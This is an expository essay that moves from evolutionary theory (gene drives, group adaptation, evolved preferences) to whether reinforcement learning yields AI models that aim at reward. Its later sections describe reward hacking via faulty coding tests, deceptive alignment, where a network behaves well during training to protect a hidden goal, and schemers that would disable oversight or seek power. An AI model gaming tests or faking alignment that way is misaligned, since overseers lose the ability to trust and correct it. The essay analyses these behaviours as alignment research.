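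Scott and West leave out drivers that gain without distorting any trait, such as Segregation Distorter, a fruit-fly driver that disables rival sperm. Selection on every gene, including the driver, favours reducing any other harm the driver does. The t haplotype also disables rival sperm, so their model doesn't predict its fate either. Suppressors can still evolve against such drivers, because losing sperm reduces a male's fertility. Chang, Handler and colleagues surveyed 90 fruit-fly strains and found widespread suppressors (*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter in a natural population*, 2025). But suppression is not inevitable. *Ancient gene drives* (2019) describes drivers that have neither taken over nor disappeared, and may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years. The t haplotype may be 1.5 to 2 million years old.

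### When a group is a maximizer

An animal is itself a group of genes and cells, so the same question arises for groups of animals. Selection within a group can favour one behaviour while selection between groups favours the opposite.

Suppose animals live in groups of four and have four offspring each if nobody helps. A helper has one fewer offspring of its own but gives the group two extra, shared equally among all four members, including the helper. Helping therefore leaves the helper with half an offspring fewer and the group with one more. Half of the population helps, and offspring inherit their parent's behaviour. In the first two rows of the table, half of the groups have three helpers and half have one. In the last row, members of a group are genetically identical, so each group has four helpers or none.

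| Groups | Covariance within groups | Covariance between groups | Helpers in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, with free competition | −0.1875 | 0.0625 | 47.2% |
| Mixed, with offspring shared equally | 0 | 0.0625 | 51.4% |
| Clonal | 0 | 0.25 | 55.6% |

The two covariances between helping and number of offspring add up to the covariance in the Price equation. With free competition, groups with more helpers do better, but each helper does worse than the non-helpers in its group, and helping declines.

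*Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) asks when a group counts as a maximizing agent in Grafen's sense. The group takes the place of the individual in the optimization programme, and the quantity maximized is the average reproductive success of its members. The paper divides the links between selection and optimization into six statements. All six hold for clonal groups. Four hold for mixed groups in which something represses competition so completely that all members have the same expected success, but none hold for groups in general.

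The exceptions for mixed groups arise when an improvement needs several members to change together. Rare mutants may never end up in the same group in the right combination, so a population of mixed groups can be stable even when a better arrangement for the group is possible. Clonal groups don't have this problem because one mutation changes every member.

By this standard, selection between groups is not enough to make groups agents. Biologists have sometimes described any trait that spreads through between-group selection as a group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen object that such a trait is generally a compromise between selection within groups and selection between them. They also argue that policing, by which members repress competition within the group, causes group adaptation and so can't be an example of it. Honeybee workers, for example, police their colony by destroying eggs laid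 by other workers, which keeps competition low. Explaining how this policing evolved requires looking at the inclusive fitness of individual workers, whose gains may differ from the colony's.

No real group is completely free of internal selection. Gardner and Grafen reply that no real organism has perfectly fair meiosis either, yet biologists have great success treating organisms as maximizers. They think treating groups as maximizers is a good approximation for some insect colonies and a poor one for most social species. Their theory assumed that groups had no class structure, so Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, have since extended it to colonies whose members cannot live outside them.

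### The wrong kind of unity

Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, accept this general approach but question whether clonal groups are the clearest case. That depends on whether "scope for selection" refers to alleles that exist in the population or to all possible alleles, a choice that also affected Grafen's result for individuals.

Suppose one of four genetically identical sisters receives food from the others and has more offspring. No existing allele can spread within the group, because all the sisters have the same alleles. But an imaginary allele that only well-fed sisters carried would spread. If possible alleles count, there is scope for selection even when every group is optimal, and the links fail. One could reply that the sisters had the same expected success before chance decided which of them would be fed. The links would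 then hold because the sisters' expected success is equal, whether or not they share genes.

Policed groups have the opposite problem. Suppose there are groups of types AAAA, BBBB and AABB, and all members of a group have equal success. AABB groups do best, while AAAA and BBBB groups are equally successful and equally common. Neither allele changes in frequency, although the groups differ in fitness. If only existing alleles count, there is no scope for selection, which contradicts the link from differences in fitness to scope for selection. This is the sickle-cell problem at the level of groups. Okasha and Paternotte don't choose between the definitions, but they show that if possible alleles count, the links hold exactly when no group has internal differences in fitness, provided that any group phenotype can arise by mutation.

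Their other objection is that the links can hold without selection having shaped the group *as* a group, and this is harder to treat as a matter of definition. The biologist George C. Williams distinguished a fleet herd of deer from a herd of fleet deer. A herd may escape predators because each deer runs fast to save itself, and the benefit to the herd is then a by-product. Likewise, a clonal group of aphids that never interact satisfies Gardner and Grafen's conditions, though it is no more organized than a pile of sand.

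Okasha and Paternotte propose a test based on what would happen if the group's members varied. If a slow deer in a fast herd would still get caught, its fate depends on its own speed. If something about the herd would give it the same chances as the others, the group itself makes a difference. Under this test, group adaptation is a claim about causes, and statistics on an existing population may not be able to settle it. I think this is right, because a theory of superorganisms should not count aphids as one just because they live near their sisters.

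### Genes as agents, and unity of purpose

If a driver prevents an animal from being a single maximizer, one option is to look for maximizers among its genes. Gardner and Welch treat each gene as an agent. They define a gene as a particular piece of DNA in a particular body, and its fitness as the number of places in the next generation's genomes that receive a copy of it. They don't treat an allele, which is a type with copies in many bodies, as an agent.

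This way of counting makes drive a form of selection instead of a correction to it. In the worked model with k = 0.75, suppose a gene has a fitness of 1 in a surviving non-carrier and 0 in an embryo that dies. In a carrier, the driver then has a fitness of 1.5 and its rival 0.5. At equilibrium, half of the driver's copies are in carriers and half are in embryos that die, while the rival's copies are split equally between carriers and non-carriers. Both types therefore have an average fitness of 0.75, and a gene would gain nothing by switching type, as at the hawk-dove equilibrium. Each type is a best response even though a quarter of the population's embryos die.

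Gardner and Welch find that when genes affect one another's success, the right quantity to treat a gene as maximizing is its inclusive fitness. A "selfish" gene may therefore be altruistic toward copies of itself in other bodies. They answer the common complaint that genes have no intentions by saying that treating a gene as an agent is only an analogy, as it is for individuals in Grafen's work.

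This approach explains fewer traits, because an agent's strategy has to be under its sole control. Gardner and Welch acknowledge that this severely limits what can count as a gene-level adaptation. A driver's ability to disable sperm may qualify, but an eye doesn't, because thousands of genes contribute to it and no single gene controls how good it will be. The gene's-eye view works best when genes within an organism conflict, but most of what biologists want to explain is produced by genes that work together.

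In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha argues that an organism can be treated as an agent only if its evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal, a condition he calls unity of purpose. If some traits promote the organism's reproduction and others promote one gene at the expense of the rest, we can't attribute a single goal to the organism. Gardner and Grafen similarly argue that an organism appears designed only because all its adaptations seem to serve the same purpose.

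The same two conditions that can turn a group into an agent also unify most animals. An animal's cells are nearly clones because they all descend from one fertilized egg, and fair meiosis represses competition among its genes. A male mouse with the t haplotype only partly meets the second condition. As long as the haplotype doesn't affect his foraging, a biologist can still treat it as an attempt to maximize his inclusive fitness, but would be wrong to explain his disabled sperm the same way.

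An organism can have unity of purpose without achieving that purpose. In the sickle-cell population, no gene gains at the expense of the others in the same body, yet most people are not optimal.

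## Does selection for fitness produce individuals that aim at fitness?

The bacterium *E. coli* reproduces successfully without aiming at fitness. The theorems about maximizing individuals do not establish whether more complex organisms aim at it.

The *selected function* of a trait is the effect that made the trait spread. An *operative aim* is a state of affairs that an organism's own mechanisms detect and act to bring about. Hunger makes an animal look for food until it is full, pain makes it pull away from whatever hurts, and attachment keeps a parent close to its infant. Selection favoured all three because animals that had them left more descendants, but none requires the animal to estimate how many it will leave.

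A biologist has to look at history to learn a trait's selected function, but at how the organism works now to learn its operative aim. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, including the particular environments in which the trait evolved.

### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. Selection, they argue, cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to suit a particular situation. Over many generations it has built mechanisms that produce behaviour in response to present conditions. Some of these mechanisms do pursue goals, but the goals are probably things like staying warm or protecting an infant. If Susan salts her eggs, a biologist should therefore ask what mechanism makes people like salt,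 and how it matched the need for salt and the supply of it in the Pleistocene, rather than how salting her eggs increases her fitness.

Some evolutionary biologists disagreed. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) quote Robin Dunbar's suggestion that varied social behaviour might follow from a single rule such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". They also quote Austin Hughes, who held that a biological explanation of present behaviour must appeal to its present contribution to inclusive fitness. Tooby and Cosmides trace such views to a confusion between selection and the mechanisms inside animals. Selection works by feedback, so it resembles the pursuit of a goal, and some animals have mechanisms that do pursue goals. People can then easily assume that an animal's goal must be the one that selection seems to have.

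Tooby and Cosmides write that the organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". Their main example comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from their earliest years and, as adults, showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism, named after Edvard Westermarck, that dampens sexual interest between people who spent their early childhood in close contact. Inbreeding is harmful, and among our foraging ancestors the children who grew up together were often siblings, so early contact was a good cue to kinship. In the kibbutzim, the same cue led people to avoid suitable partners.

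A researcher who expected people to maximize fitness in present conditions would look for a hidden benefit in avoiding kibbutz-mates, perhaps that strangers are easier to deceive than people who have known you since infancy. Tooby and Cosmides object that one can always find such a benefit by adding enough circumstances to the story. Explanations that appeal to the past can be just as flexible, since nobody can watch our ancestors, but this one can be tested. If early contact is the cue for the aversion, siblings raised apart should lack it.

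Executing and maximizing are compatible. A chess program only executes instructions, but it typically estimates how good each position is and chooses moves that raise that estimate, so it has an operative aim in the sense used here. The kibbutz children's mechanism responds to shared childhood, and the explanation doesn't require it to contain an estimate of fitness.

Tooby and Cosmides go further and say that a goal like "have as many offspring as possible" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. A person can decide to have as many children as possible, so the claim is too strong if it means that no one can have such a goal. It is more plausible if it means that no system could work out, for each choice, which option will leave the most descendants. An animal gets no signal of that number until long after it has acted, but hunger and pain give it quick signals that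 used to correlate with that number.

### Contraception and diet

People keep following the quick signal of taste even when it no longer predicts the slow result, fitness. LessWrong's *Adaptation Executors* observes that if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Instead, taste suits an environment where calories were scarce, because evolution is too slow to have adapted it to the recent change.

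Contraception is a better test of people's aims than diet. Someone who aimed at fitness might eat badly out of ignorance, but people use contraception because they know it prevents pregnancy. Before it was available, sex often led to children, so a desire for sex could spread without any desire for descendants. With contraception, people can satisfy the desire for sex without having children, and many who could raise another child choose not to.

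People who limit births could still be aiming at fitness. In the clutch-size example, birds that laid six eggs raised fewer young than birds that laid five, and a couple might have more grandchildren by raising two children well than by raising six badly. But this explanation needs evidence that smaller families do lead to more grandchildren. It also doesn't cover people who choose to have no children, unless they help their relatives enough to make up for it.

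A defender of the individual as maximizer can reply that these cases only show that the environment has changed. Selection could not have prepared people for the contraceptive pill, so the pill is no evidence about how well their behaviour served their fitness in the conditions in which it evolved. This is a good defence of the as-if claim if the claim is limited to those conditions, but it doesn't support the claim that people aim at fitness. While sex and reproduction went together, wanting one led to much the same behaviour as wanting the other, and the change in the environment lets us tell the two apart. Someone who aimed at descendants would have treated contraception as a way to time births.

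Selection still acts on humans, and a heritable desire to have children should spread more easily now than it did when a desire for sex was enough to produce them. Tooby and Cosmides regard present selection as producing future adaptations, and they mention one fairly recent change, the ability of adults in herding populations to digest milk. So human aims might move closer to fitness in the long run.

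### Would optimizers take over?

The human case shows that selection can produce organisms that don't aim at fitness. Perhaps that is only because no mutant with that aim ever appeared. Economists have asked what would happen if some individuals chose whatever would bring them the most offspring while others followed simpler rules.

*On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) describes a game in which such optimizers do not take over. Individuals meet in random pairs, and an individual's payoff is its number of offspring, which inherit its way of playing. Three of the four strategies, A, B and C, work like rock, paper and scissors. The winner gets 2.35, the loser gets 0, and two players with the same strategy get 1 each. The fourth strategy, D, gets 1.1 against A, B or C, which each get 0.1 against it, and 0 against itself.

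D is never the best choice. Picking A, B or C at random averages about 1.12 against those three strategies, where D gets 1.1, and 0.1 against D, where D gets nothing. But suppose half of the population inherits D and the other half are optimizers, who inherit the rule "play the best response to what the population did last generation". The optimizers all reach the same answer, so they always tie with one another. Each gets 1 from half of its meetings and 0.1 from the other half, or 0.55 on average. D players get 1.1 from half of their meetings and nothing from the rest, which is also 0.55. If optimizers become more common, D does better than they do, so the population returns to an even split.

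The optimizers do badly because they expect others to repeat last generation's play. An individual that foresaw the optimizers' next move and played what beats it would get 1.225. One that chose among A, B and C at random would get about 0.61, so it too would spread. Dekel and Scotchmer prove more generally that if individuals can inherit any random mixture of strategies, and all mixtures are present at the start, then strategies that are never a best response die out.

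The game therefore shows that trying to do well against a mistaken forecast can be no better than a fixed bad habit, not that skilful optimizing fails. The proof about mixtures also doesn't assume that anyone aims at offspring, because an individual that chooses at random doesn't forecast or calculate.

### A contest in which a different goal pays

Even an individual that forecasts perfectly may do worse for aiming at its own payoff. Suppose two individuals draw on the same resource, and each chooses an effort, q₁ or q₂. The first one's payoff is

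q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂),

so each unit of effort brings in less as total effort rises. The second one's payoff is q₂(1 − q₁ − q₂). These payoffs decide whose offspring spread.

An individual that wants the highest payoff for itself should choose an effort of (1 − q₂)/2, half of what the other leaves. Two such maximizers each choose ⅓. If a player that always chooses 0.5 replaces one of them, and its opponent knows this, the opponent does best to cut its effort to 0.25. An opponent that takes the new player for an ordinary maximizer stays at ⅓.

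| First player, against a payoff maximizer | First player's effort | Opponent's effort | First player's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also a maximizer | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Insists on 0.5, and the opponent knows | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Insists on 0.5, but the opponent doesn't know | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.056 |

A player that ignores its payoff thus earns more than one that maximizes it, but only if the opponent can tell which type it faces. When insistence is visible, it spreads while it is rare but doesn't take over, because two insistent players use up the whole resource and get nothing. The population settles at two insistent players for every nine maximizers, and each type earns about 0.102. When insistence is hidden, maximizers earn more however common they are, and insistence disappears.

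In this literature, individuals inherit preferences and act on them, while actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2006) shows that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's view of its payoffs, some amount of the distortion benefits the player.

A small departure shows why. A player that insists on 0.34 instead of ⅓ loses less than 0.00005 if nobody notices, because payoffs are nearly flat around the best response. If the opponent knows and gives way, the player gains about 0.001, more than twenty times as much. In general, a small distortion barely lowers its owner's payoff directly, but it can have a larger effect by changing what others do. If that change hurts the owner, the opposite distortion would help.

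An early version of *What to Maximize If You Must* also reports that payoff maximization need not prevail when individuals observe preferences imperfectly. In the contest, a player that insists on 0.5 among maximizers earns more than they do only if opponents recognize its goal more than two thirds of the time. But if opponents recognize goals only half of the time, a player that insists on 0.39 still earns about 0.113, slightly more than a maximizer does. A goal that is harder to recognize has to stay closer to payoff maximization to keep this advantage.

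In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2006) also worked out which bias a whole population ends up with. Their players overestimate or underestimate the size of the resource, and opponents respond to the bias. If almost everyone is unbiased, the best bias in the contest is to act as if the resource were 1.25 instead of 1, which leads to an effort of 0.5, the same as the insistent player's. As biased players become common, they give way less to one another, and the best bias shrinks. When each player's effort affects the other's return nearly as much as its own, the population converges to acting as if the resource were about 1.2. Everyone then chooses an effort of about 0.4 and earns about 0.08. Unbiased players would earn 0.111 among themselves, but a single unbiased player in this population would earn only about 0.071.

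The same bias can also raise everyone's payoff. If each player's effort adds half its amount to the other's return per unit of effort, instead of reducing it, unbiased players earn 0.444 each. Players who overestimate the resource work harder, their partners do the same in response, and the population converges to a bias of 0.09 and a payoff of 0.463. In the model, players end up unbiased only when they have no effect on each other.

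In the model, someone who overestimates the resource by 0.2 makes exactly the same choices as someone who sees it correctly and enjoys each unit of effort for its own sake. The first may seem to aim at payoff and merely hold a false belief, but selection depends on choices, so it cannot favour one over the other here. Heifetz and colleagues point to evidence that judges, engineers and managers are often overconfident. That fits their model, but economists have proposed other explanations, and surveys cannot show that opponents' reactions caused overconfidence to evolve.

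The models also limit which individuals can appear. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* raises the objection that mutants can invade any inefficient population if they copy the residents' behaviour toward residents and cooperate with each other. In the overconfident population, such mutants would earn 0.08 against residents, the same as residents earn, but could earn 0.125 with each other by holding their effort to 0.25. They would have to recognize their own kind, and learning and carrying out this conditional strategy would reduce their fitness. If the reduction is large enough, simpler preferences may survive.

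### When nobody can see a goal

A player's goal can't influence opponents who can't observe it. Insistence then has no advantage, and when partners meet at random, a population of payoff maximizers is secure against insistent players. But a population whose members play ⅓ out of habit earns the same. Selection would favour maximizers over habitual players only if circumstances varied. If the resource shrank from 1 to 0.6, maximizers would cut their effort to 0.2 and earn 0.04 each, while a habitual player among them would still play ⅓ and earn 0.022.

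Partners don't always meet at random. Relatives interact more often than strangers do, and people may learn their values from the same neighbours they deal with. Economists call such matching *assortative*. The index of assortativity is roughly the chance that an individual of a rare type has a partner of the same type. The index is zero for random pairs and ½ for siblings.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo moralis*, asked which preferences are stable under assortative matching when nobody can observe anyone else's. They found that stable preferences combine the individual's own payoff with the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. They describe the second goal as doing the right thing if others did likewise. In a longer version of the paper, Alger and Weibull (2012) state that the stable weight on this moral goal equals the index of assortativity, k, and the weight on the individual's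 own payoff is 1 − k. For siblings who later disperse, Lehmann and colleagues derived the same goal with relatedness in place of k.

In the contest, players with this goal each choose an effort of 1/(3 + k). With random matching (k = 0), they choose the selfish effort of ⅓. With k = ½, they choose about 0.286, and each earns 0.122 instead of 0.111. A rare selfish type in this population would choose about 0.343. It would do well against moral partners, but half of its partners would also be selfish, so it would average only 0.118 and die out. Effort is therefore below ⅓ when goals are hidden and matching is assortative, compared with 0.4 when goals were visible and matching was random.

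Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, extended the analysis to groups of any size and found that selfishness is unstable whenever matching is at all assortative. This is a strong reason to doubt that selection generally favours individuals that aim only at their own reproduction, and it applies even when nobody can observe their aims.

It is weaker evidence that individuals should have a moral goal in particular. Suppose a player adds half of its partner's payoff to its own and ignores what would happen if everyone acted alike. In the contest, a population of such altruists also settles at an effort of 0.286, so its members earn the same as the moral players. The two goals lead to different choices in other games, such as the one where siblings can hunt or stay at home. When nobody else hunts, an altruist stays at home, while a player with the moral goal goes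 hunting.

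## Why might gradient descent not produce models that aim at reward?

Engineers who use reinforcement learning choose the reward, but they don't choose what the trained network aims at, if it aims at anything. Gradient descent changes the weights until the network's behaviour scores well, and many internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A network's aim could therefore differ from its reward, as hunger differs from fitness.

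### Objectives that nobody wrote

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worked out this possibility in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, but the person who designed it was. Gradient descent is also an optimizer, because it searches for weights that score well. If it finds a network that works by comparing plans, there are two optimizers, and their objectives can differ. The paper calls the training objective the *base objective* and the network's own objective the *mesa-objective* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

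Gradient descent responds to a network's outputs on the training data, regardless of the mesa-objective that produced them. Suppose a network is trained to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward for reaching a door. A network that aims at doors and one that aims at red things will earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the network that aims at red things will head for the furniture, and it may navigate there skilfully.

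A mesa-objective can also be a cause or an effect of what the trainers want. One of the paper's imaginary cleaning robots aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans well until it finds that it can vacuum the soil in a potted plant instead.

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why training might favour such stand-ins. First, a network that aims at a reliable proxy can use its computation for planning instead of working out what would serve the base objective in each situation. Second, gradient descent builds a network in small steps, and the proxy needs less machinery. The sweeping robot needs only a model of how its actions affect sweeping, while a robot that aims at the base objective also needs a model of how sweeping affects its score.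 Networks might therefore learn to pursue proxies first, and perhaps the base objective later. Both arguments are informal, and the paper includes no trained network as an example.

The paper's framework applies only to networks that search, and whether training produces such networks depends partly on how varied the tasks are. The paper measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits. It can use them all to tune responses to each kind of situation, or use 300 to build a search procedure that contributes 20 bits wherever the network uses it, and the rest for tuning. With ten kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each one 100 bits, and the mixed approach gives 70 + 20 = 90. With a hundred kinds, tuning alone gives each one 10 bits, and the mixed approach gives 7 + 20 = 27. Varied tasks therefore favour search, but the calculation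 doesn't show what the network would search for.

### Turner's two claims

Hubinger and colleagues argued that a learned objective might differ from the training objective. Turner's 2022 essay is about reward in particular, and its argument doesn't assume that the network performs search. His first claim is that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake, though he expects capable agents to care somewhat about reward, alongside stronger values.

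Turner's second claim is that reward is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement, which strengthens some computations in the network and weakens others. Researchers often treat it instead as a statement of how good each outcome is, much like a utility function in economics.

The second claim could be true even if the first is false. If a network's thoughts about reward lead to well-rewarded actions, reinforcement will strengthen those thoughts, and the network may become a reward optimizer. Turner acknowledges that this can happen but doubts that it usually does.

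In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free method adjusts the policy directly, without learning to predict the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan.

### What one update does

Only actions that the network took contribute to the policy gradient, and each adds a term Rᵢ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ). The factor ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction of weight change that raises that action's log-probability most steeply. The return Rᵢ sets how far the weights move, and a negative return reverses the direction.

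When a robot gets a reward for putting a can in a bin, the update strengthens whatever made that action likely. If the robot's network recognized rubbish and directed the arm to reach for it, the update strengthens those computations. It strengthens computations about reward only if they helped produce the action.

With two actions, it is easy to work out the average update. Suppose the network takes the first action with probability p and earns r₁, and otherwise takes the second and earns r₂. Let the adjustable number be the log-odds of the first action, log[p/(1 − p)]. Raising the log-odds slightly changes the log-probability of the first action at a rate of 1 − p and that of the second at a rate of −p. The average update is therefore

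p × r₁(1 − p) + (1 − p) × r₂(−p) = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂).

If the probability p of the first action is 0.5 and that action gives 1 more unit of reward than the second, the gradient is 0.25. If each update adds the gradient to the log-odds, the network takes the better action 90% of the time after 13 updates. If the first action instead has a probability of one in a million and gives 10 more units of reward, the gradient is only about 0.00001, although the difference in reward is ten times as large. At the same step size, the action would take about 100,000 updates to become common.

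### Rewards that training never reaches

Suppose a button in a locked cupboard gives a tidying robot far more reward than tidying does. If the robot almost never opens the cupboard, training will hardly reinforce pressing the button. Turner compares the robot with a person who never craves an addictive drug because they never try it. Some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores far more thoroughly than any real agent could. Turner observes that an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

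The numbers above are averages, so a single training run could turn out differently. Most runs would never include a one-in-a-million action, but one occurrence could have a large effect. If the update uses the full surplus of 10 over the usual return, it raises the action's log-odds by about 10, which takes its probability from one in a million to about one in fifty. PPO prevents such jumps by "clipping" its updates. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts the usual limit at about a 20% change in an action's probability per step, which would raise the probability only to about 1.2 in a million.

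The exploration argument explains why a robot may never learn to press the button, but not why the robot tidies. It could tidy *because* tidying brings reward, even if it has never seen the cupboard open. Such a robot would press the button as soon as it understood what the button did.

To rule this out, Turner also had to assume that a network early in training has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. He asked why the robot, if it tidies a room with blue walls, would come to think of tidying as a means to reward any more than as a means to blue walls. The comparison is good for a network that starts from random weights, but today's language models first learn to predict large amounts of text (a stage called pretraining), some of which is about rewards, tests and grading. In 2025 Turner added that he had not appreciated this in 2022, and that training on human feedback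 may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

### Two aims with the same score

Turner's other main argument, which doesn't depend on exploration, is that selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies reward in training. Suppose a network earns a reward whenever it completes a task and never otherwise. Whether it aims at completing tasks or at reward, it takes the same actions, earns the same returns and receives equally strong reinforcement. A high score is therefore no evidence that a network aims at reward.

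A high score is no evidence that the network aims at the task, either. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, since the reward arrives only when the lamp lights up. But a network that aims to press the button and one that aims to light the lamp both press the button as often as they can, so we can't distinguish them by their scores.

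When two aims earn the same reward, which one a network learns can depend on how often it acts on each at the start. Suppose a network acts on one aim 10% of the time and on another 1% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The policy gradient reinforces the first aim more because the network acts on it more often. By the time the two aims together account for 90% of the network's behaviour, the first is nearly 80 times as common as the second, up from ten times. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". It supports Turner's argument if networks start out thinking mostly about tasks, but weakens it if pretraining has made thoughts about grading common.

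### When the reward is wrong

The argument about equal scores holds only if reward and task completion coincide throughout training, and critics of Turner's essay objected that they rarely do. Automatic tests of computer programs contain mistakes, and people sometimes approve of answers that are only persuasive. When reward and task completion differ, a network that aims at the task loses reward.

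Suppose 2% of the tests in a set of coding exercises reject correct programs and accept a particular wrong answer. A network that always writes correct programs averages a reward of 0.98, and one that always writes whatever the test accepts averages 1. If a network starts out equally likely to take either approach, the gradient toward the second is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. This gradient is small but points the same way at every update, and after about 660 updates the network writes whatever the test accepts 90% of the time. This requires no unusual exploration, because the faulty tests are part of ordinary training.

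This is a serious problem for the idea that training will make a network aim at the task its designers had in mind, but it is weaker evidence that the network will aim at reward. A network could also average a reward of 1 by writing correct programs in general and giving the wrong answers that the faulty 2% of tests accept. It would have learned an exception for each kind of mistake, and it might do nothing unusual when it met a new kind. The more varied the mistakes, the more exceptions such a network needs, and the simpler it is by comparison to work out what the test will accept.

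### Systems that plan

Some systems do aim at reward, because engineers built them to. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, considers how a game might continue and prefers moves that lead to positions where it estimates a high chance of winning. Its training rewards winning, so an internal estimate of reward steers its choices. Turner also concedes that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, would maximize reward, because it is defined to do so.

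However, AlphaZero searches only through board positions and legal moves. Its search cannot include getting a win recorded without winning, so there is never a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, as in Turner's definition. The example shows that a reinforcement learning system can pursue reward explicitly, which is why Turner's restriction to model-free methods matters. But it doesn't show what gradient descent would produce by itself, because AlphaZero's engineers wrote the search procedure by hand.

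Even a system with a hand-written planner may not aim at the true reward. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a design in which one network learns to predict the reward and a separate planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Training corrects wrong predictions directly, even those that happen to produce good behaviour. But a predictor trained only on mazes with red doors might predict a reward for reaching red furniture, and the planner would then send the system there.

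The restriction to model-free methods also gives less protection than it seems to, because a model-free method can produce a network that plans. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained model-free agents to search for food in simulated landscapes. The agents had recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and developed memories of food patches and an implicit form of planning. As far as the experiment shows, they planned about food, so they are not evidence of an aim at reward.

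### Learning from reward after training has stopped

A network can also learn to respond to reward while its weights stay fixed. Gwern's disagreement with Turner rests largely on such cases. For example, suppose one lever pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and they swap places about once every thousand pulls. A network that receives no input can at best learn to favour one lever, and after a swap it keeps pulling that lever until further training changes its weights.

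The same policy gradient can also train a recurrent network that receives its past payoffs as input. After a long run of payoffs, each failure quadruples the odds that the levers have been swapped. The fifth failure in a row makes a swap more likely than not, so the policy with the highest return changes levers at that point. A network that has learned this policy changes levers without any change in its weights. In effect, the policy gradient has trained the network to run a second learning procedure, which does follow reward.

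This refutes the idea that a model-free method can never produce an agent that pursues reward. The network would follow false payoff readings as readily as true ones, as we would expect if it aimed at its reward signal. But in training it only chose between two levers, and it might not look for rewards anywhere else.

### Knowing how training works

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a network can acquire information about the base objective, which is what its trainers reward. Gradient descent may build the information into the weights because doing so improves the score, or the network may get it from its inputs, such as documents about AI training. In the second case, the network may represent the base objective without having it as its own objective.

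OpenAI defines a reward-seeking model as one that represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that value it only as a means of protecting some other objective. Turner's first claim is only that models will not mainly value approval for its own sake.

In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a network can end each of five episodes in corner A or corner B of a small grid. Its trainers reward A, but the network aims to reach B in as many episodes as possible. The first two episodes are training, and if the network goes to B in either of them, an update makes it aim at A from then on. A network that knows all this can reach B once by going there immediately, or three times by going to A until training ends. It therefore goes to A during training and earns full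 reward without valuing reward. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. It requires that the network have an aim that extends beyond the next update, know something about what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end.

Turner uses similar reasoning to argue against expecting models to optimize for reward. If a robot aims at tidiness and understands that pressing its reward button would reinforce button-pressing, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because otherwise it would stop tidying. This assumes that the robot has a stable aim other than reward by the time it understands its training. The same foresight also gives it a reason to do whatever its graders reward, even when they didn't intend that behavior, so that no update changes its aim. Understanding its training may therefore keep a network from coming to value reward, while making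 it behave like a reward-seeker throughout training.

### Asking which motives get reinforced

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*, a framework for comparing these possibilities. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the model traces the consequences of each "cognitive pattern", a piece of a network's thinking that influences what the network does. One possible consequence is that the pattern keeps its influence through deployment, when people use the finished system. The patterns most likely to have that influence are those whose actions during training do most to cause it. Researchers in this area call this influence "fitness", although it doesn't involve offspring.

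Three kinds of motive do well by this standard, and they can lead to the same behaviour in training. For example, when a faulty test accepts only a wrong answer, all three can lead a model to give that answer.

| Motive | Why the model gives the wrong answer | What it might do in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| *Fitness-seeker*: aims at influence in deployment, or at something that leads directly to it, such as reward | The answer earns reward | Look for new ways to score highly |
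| *Schemer*: has a long-term goal that influence would serve | A high score helps it to reach deployment with its goal intact | Disable oversight or try to gain power |
| *Kludge*: a mixture of aims that happened to pay in training | It has learned to satisfy tests of this kind | Keep its old habits, probably without any ambitious new strategy |

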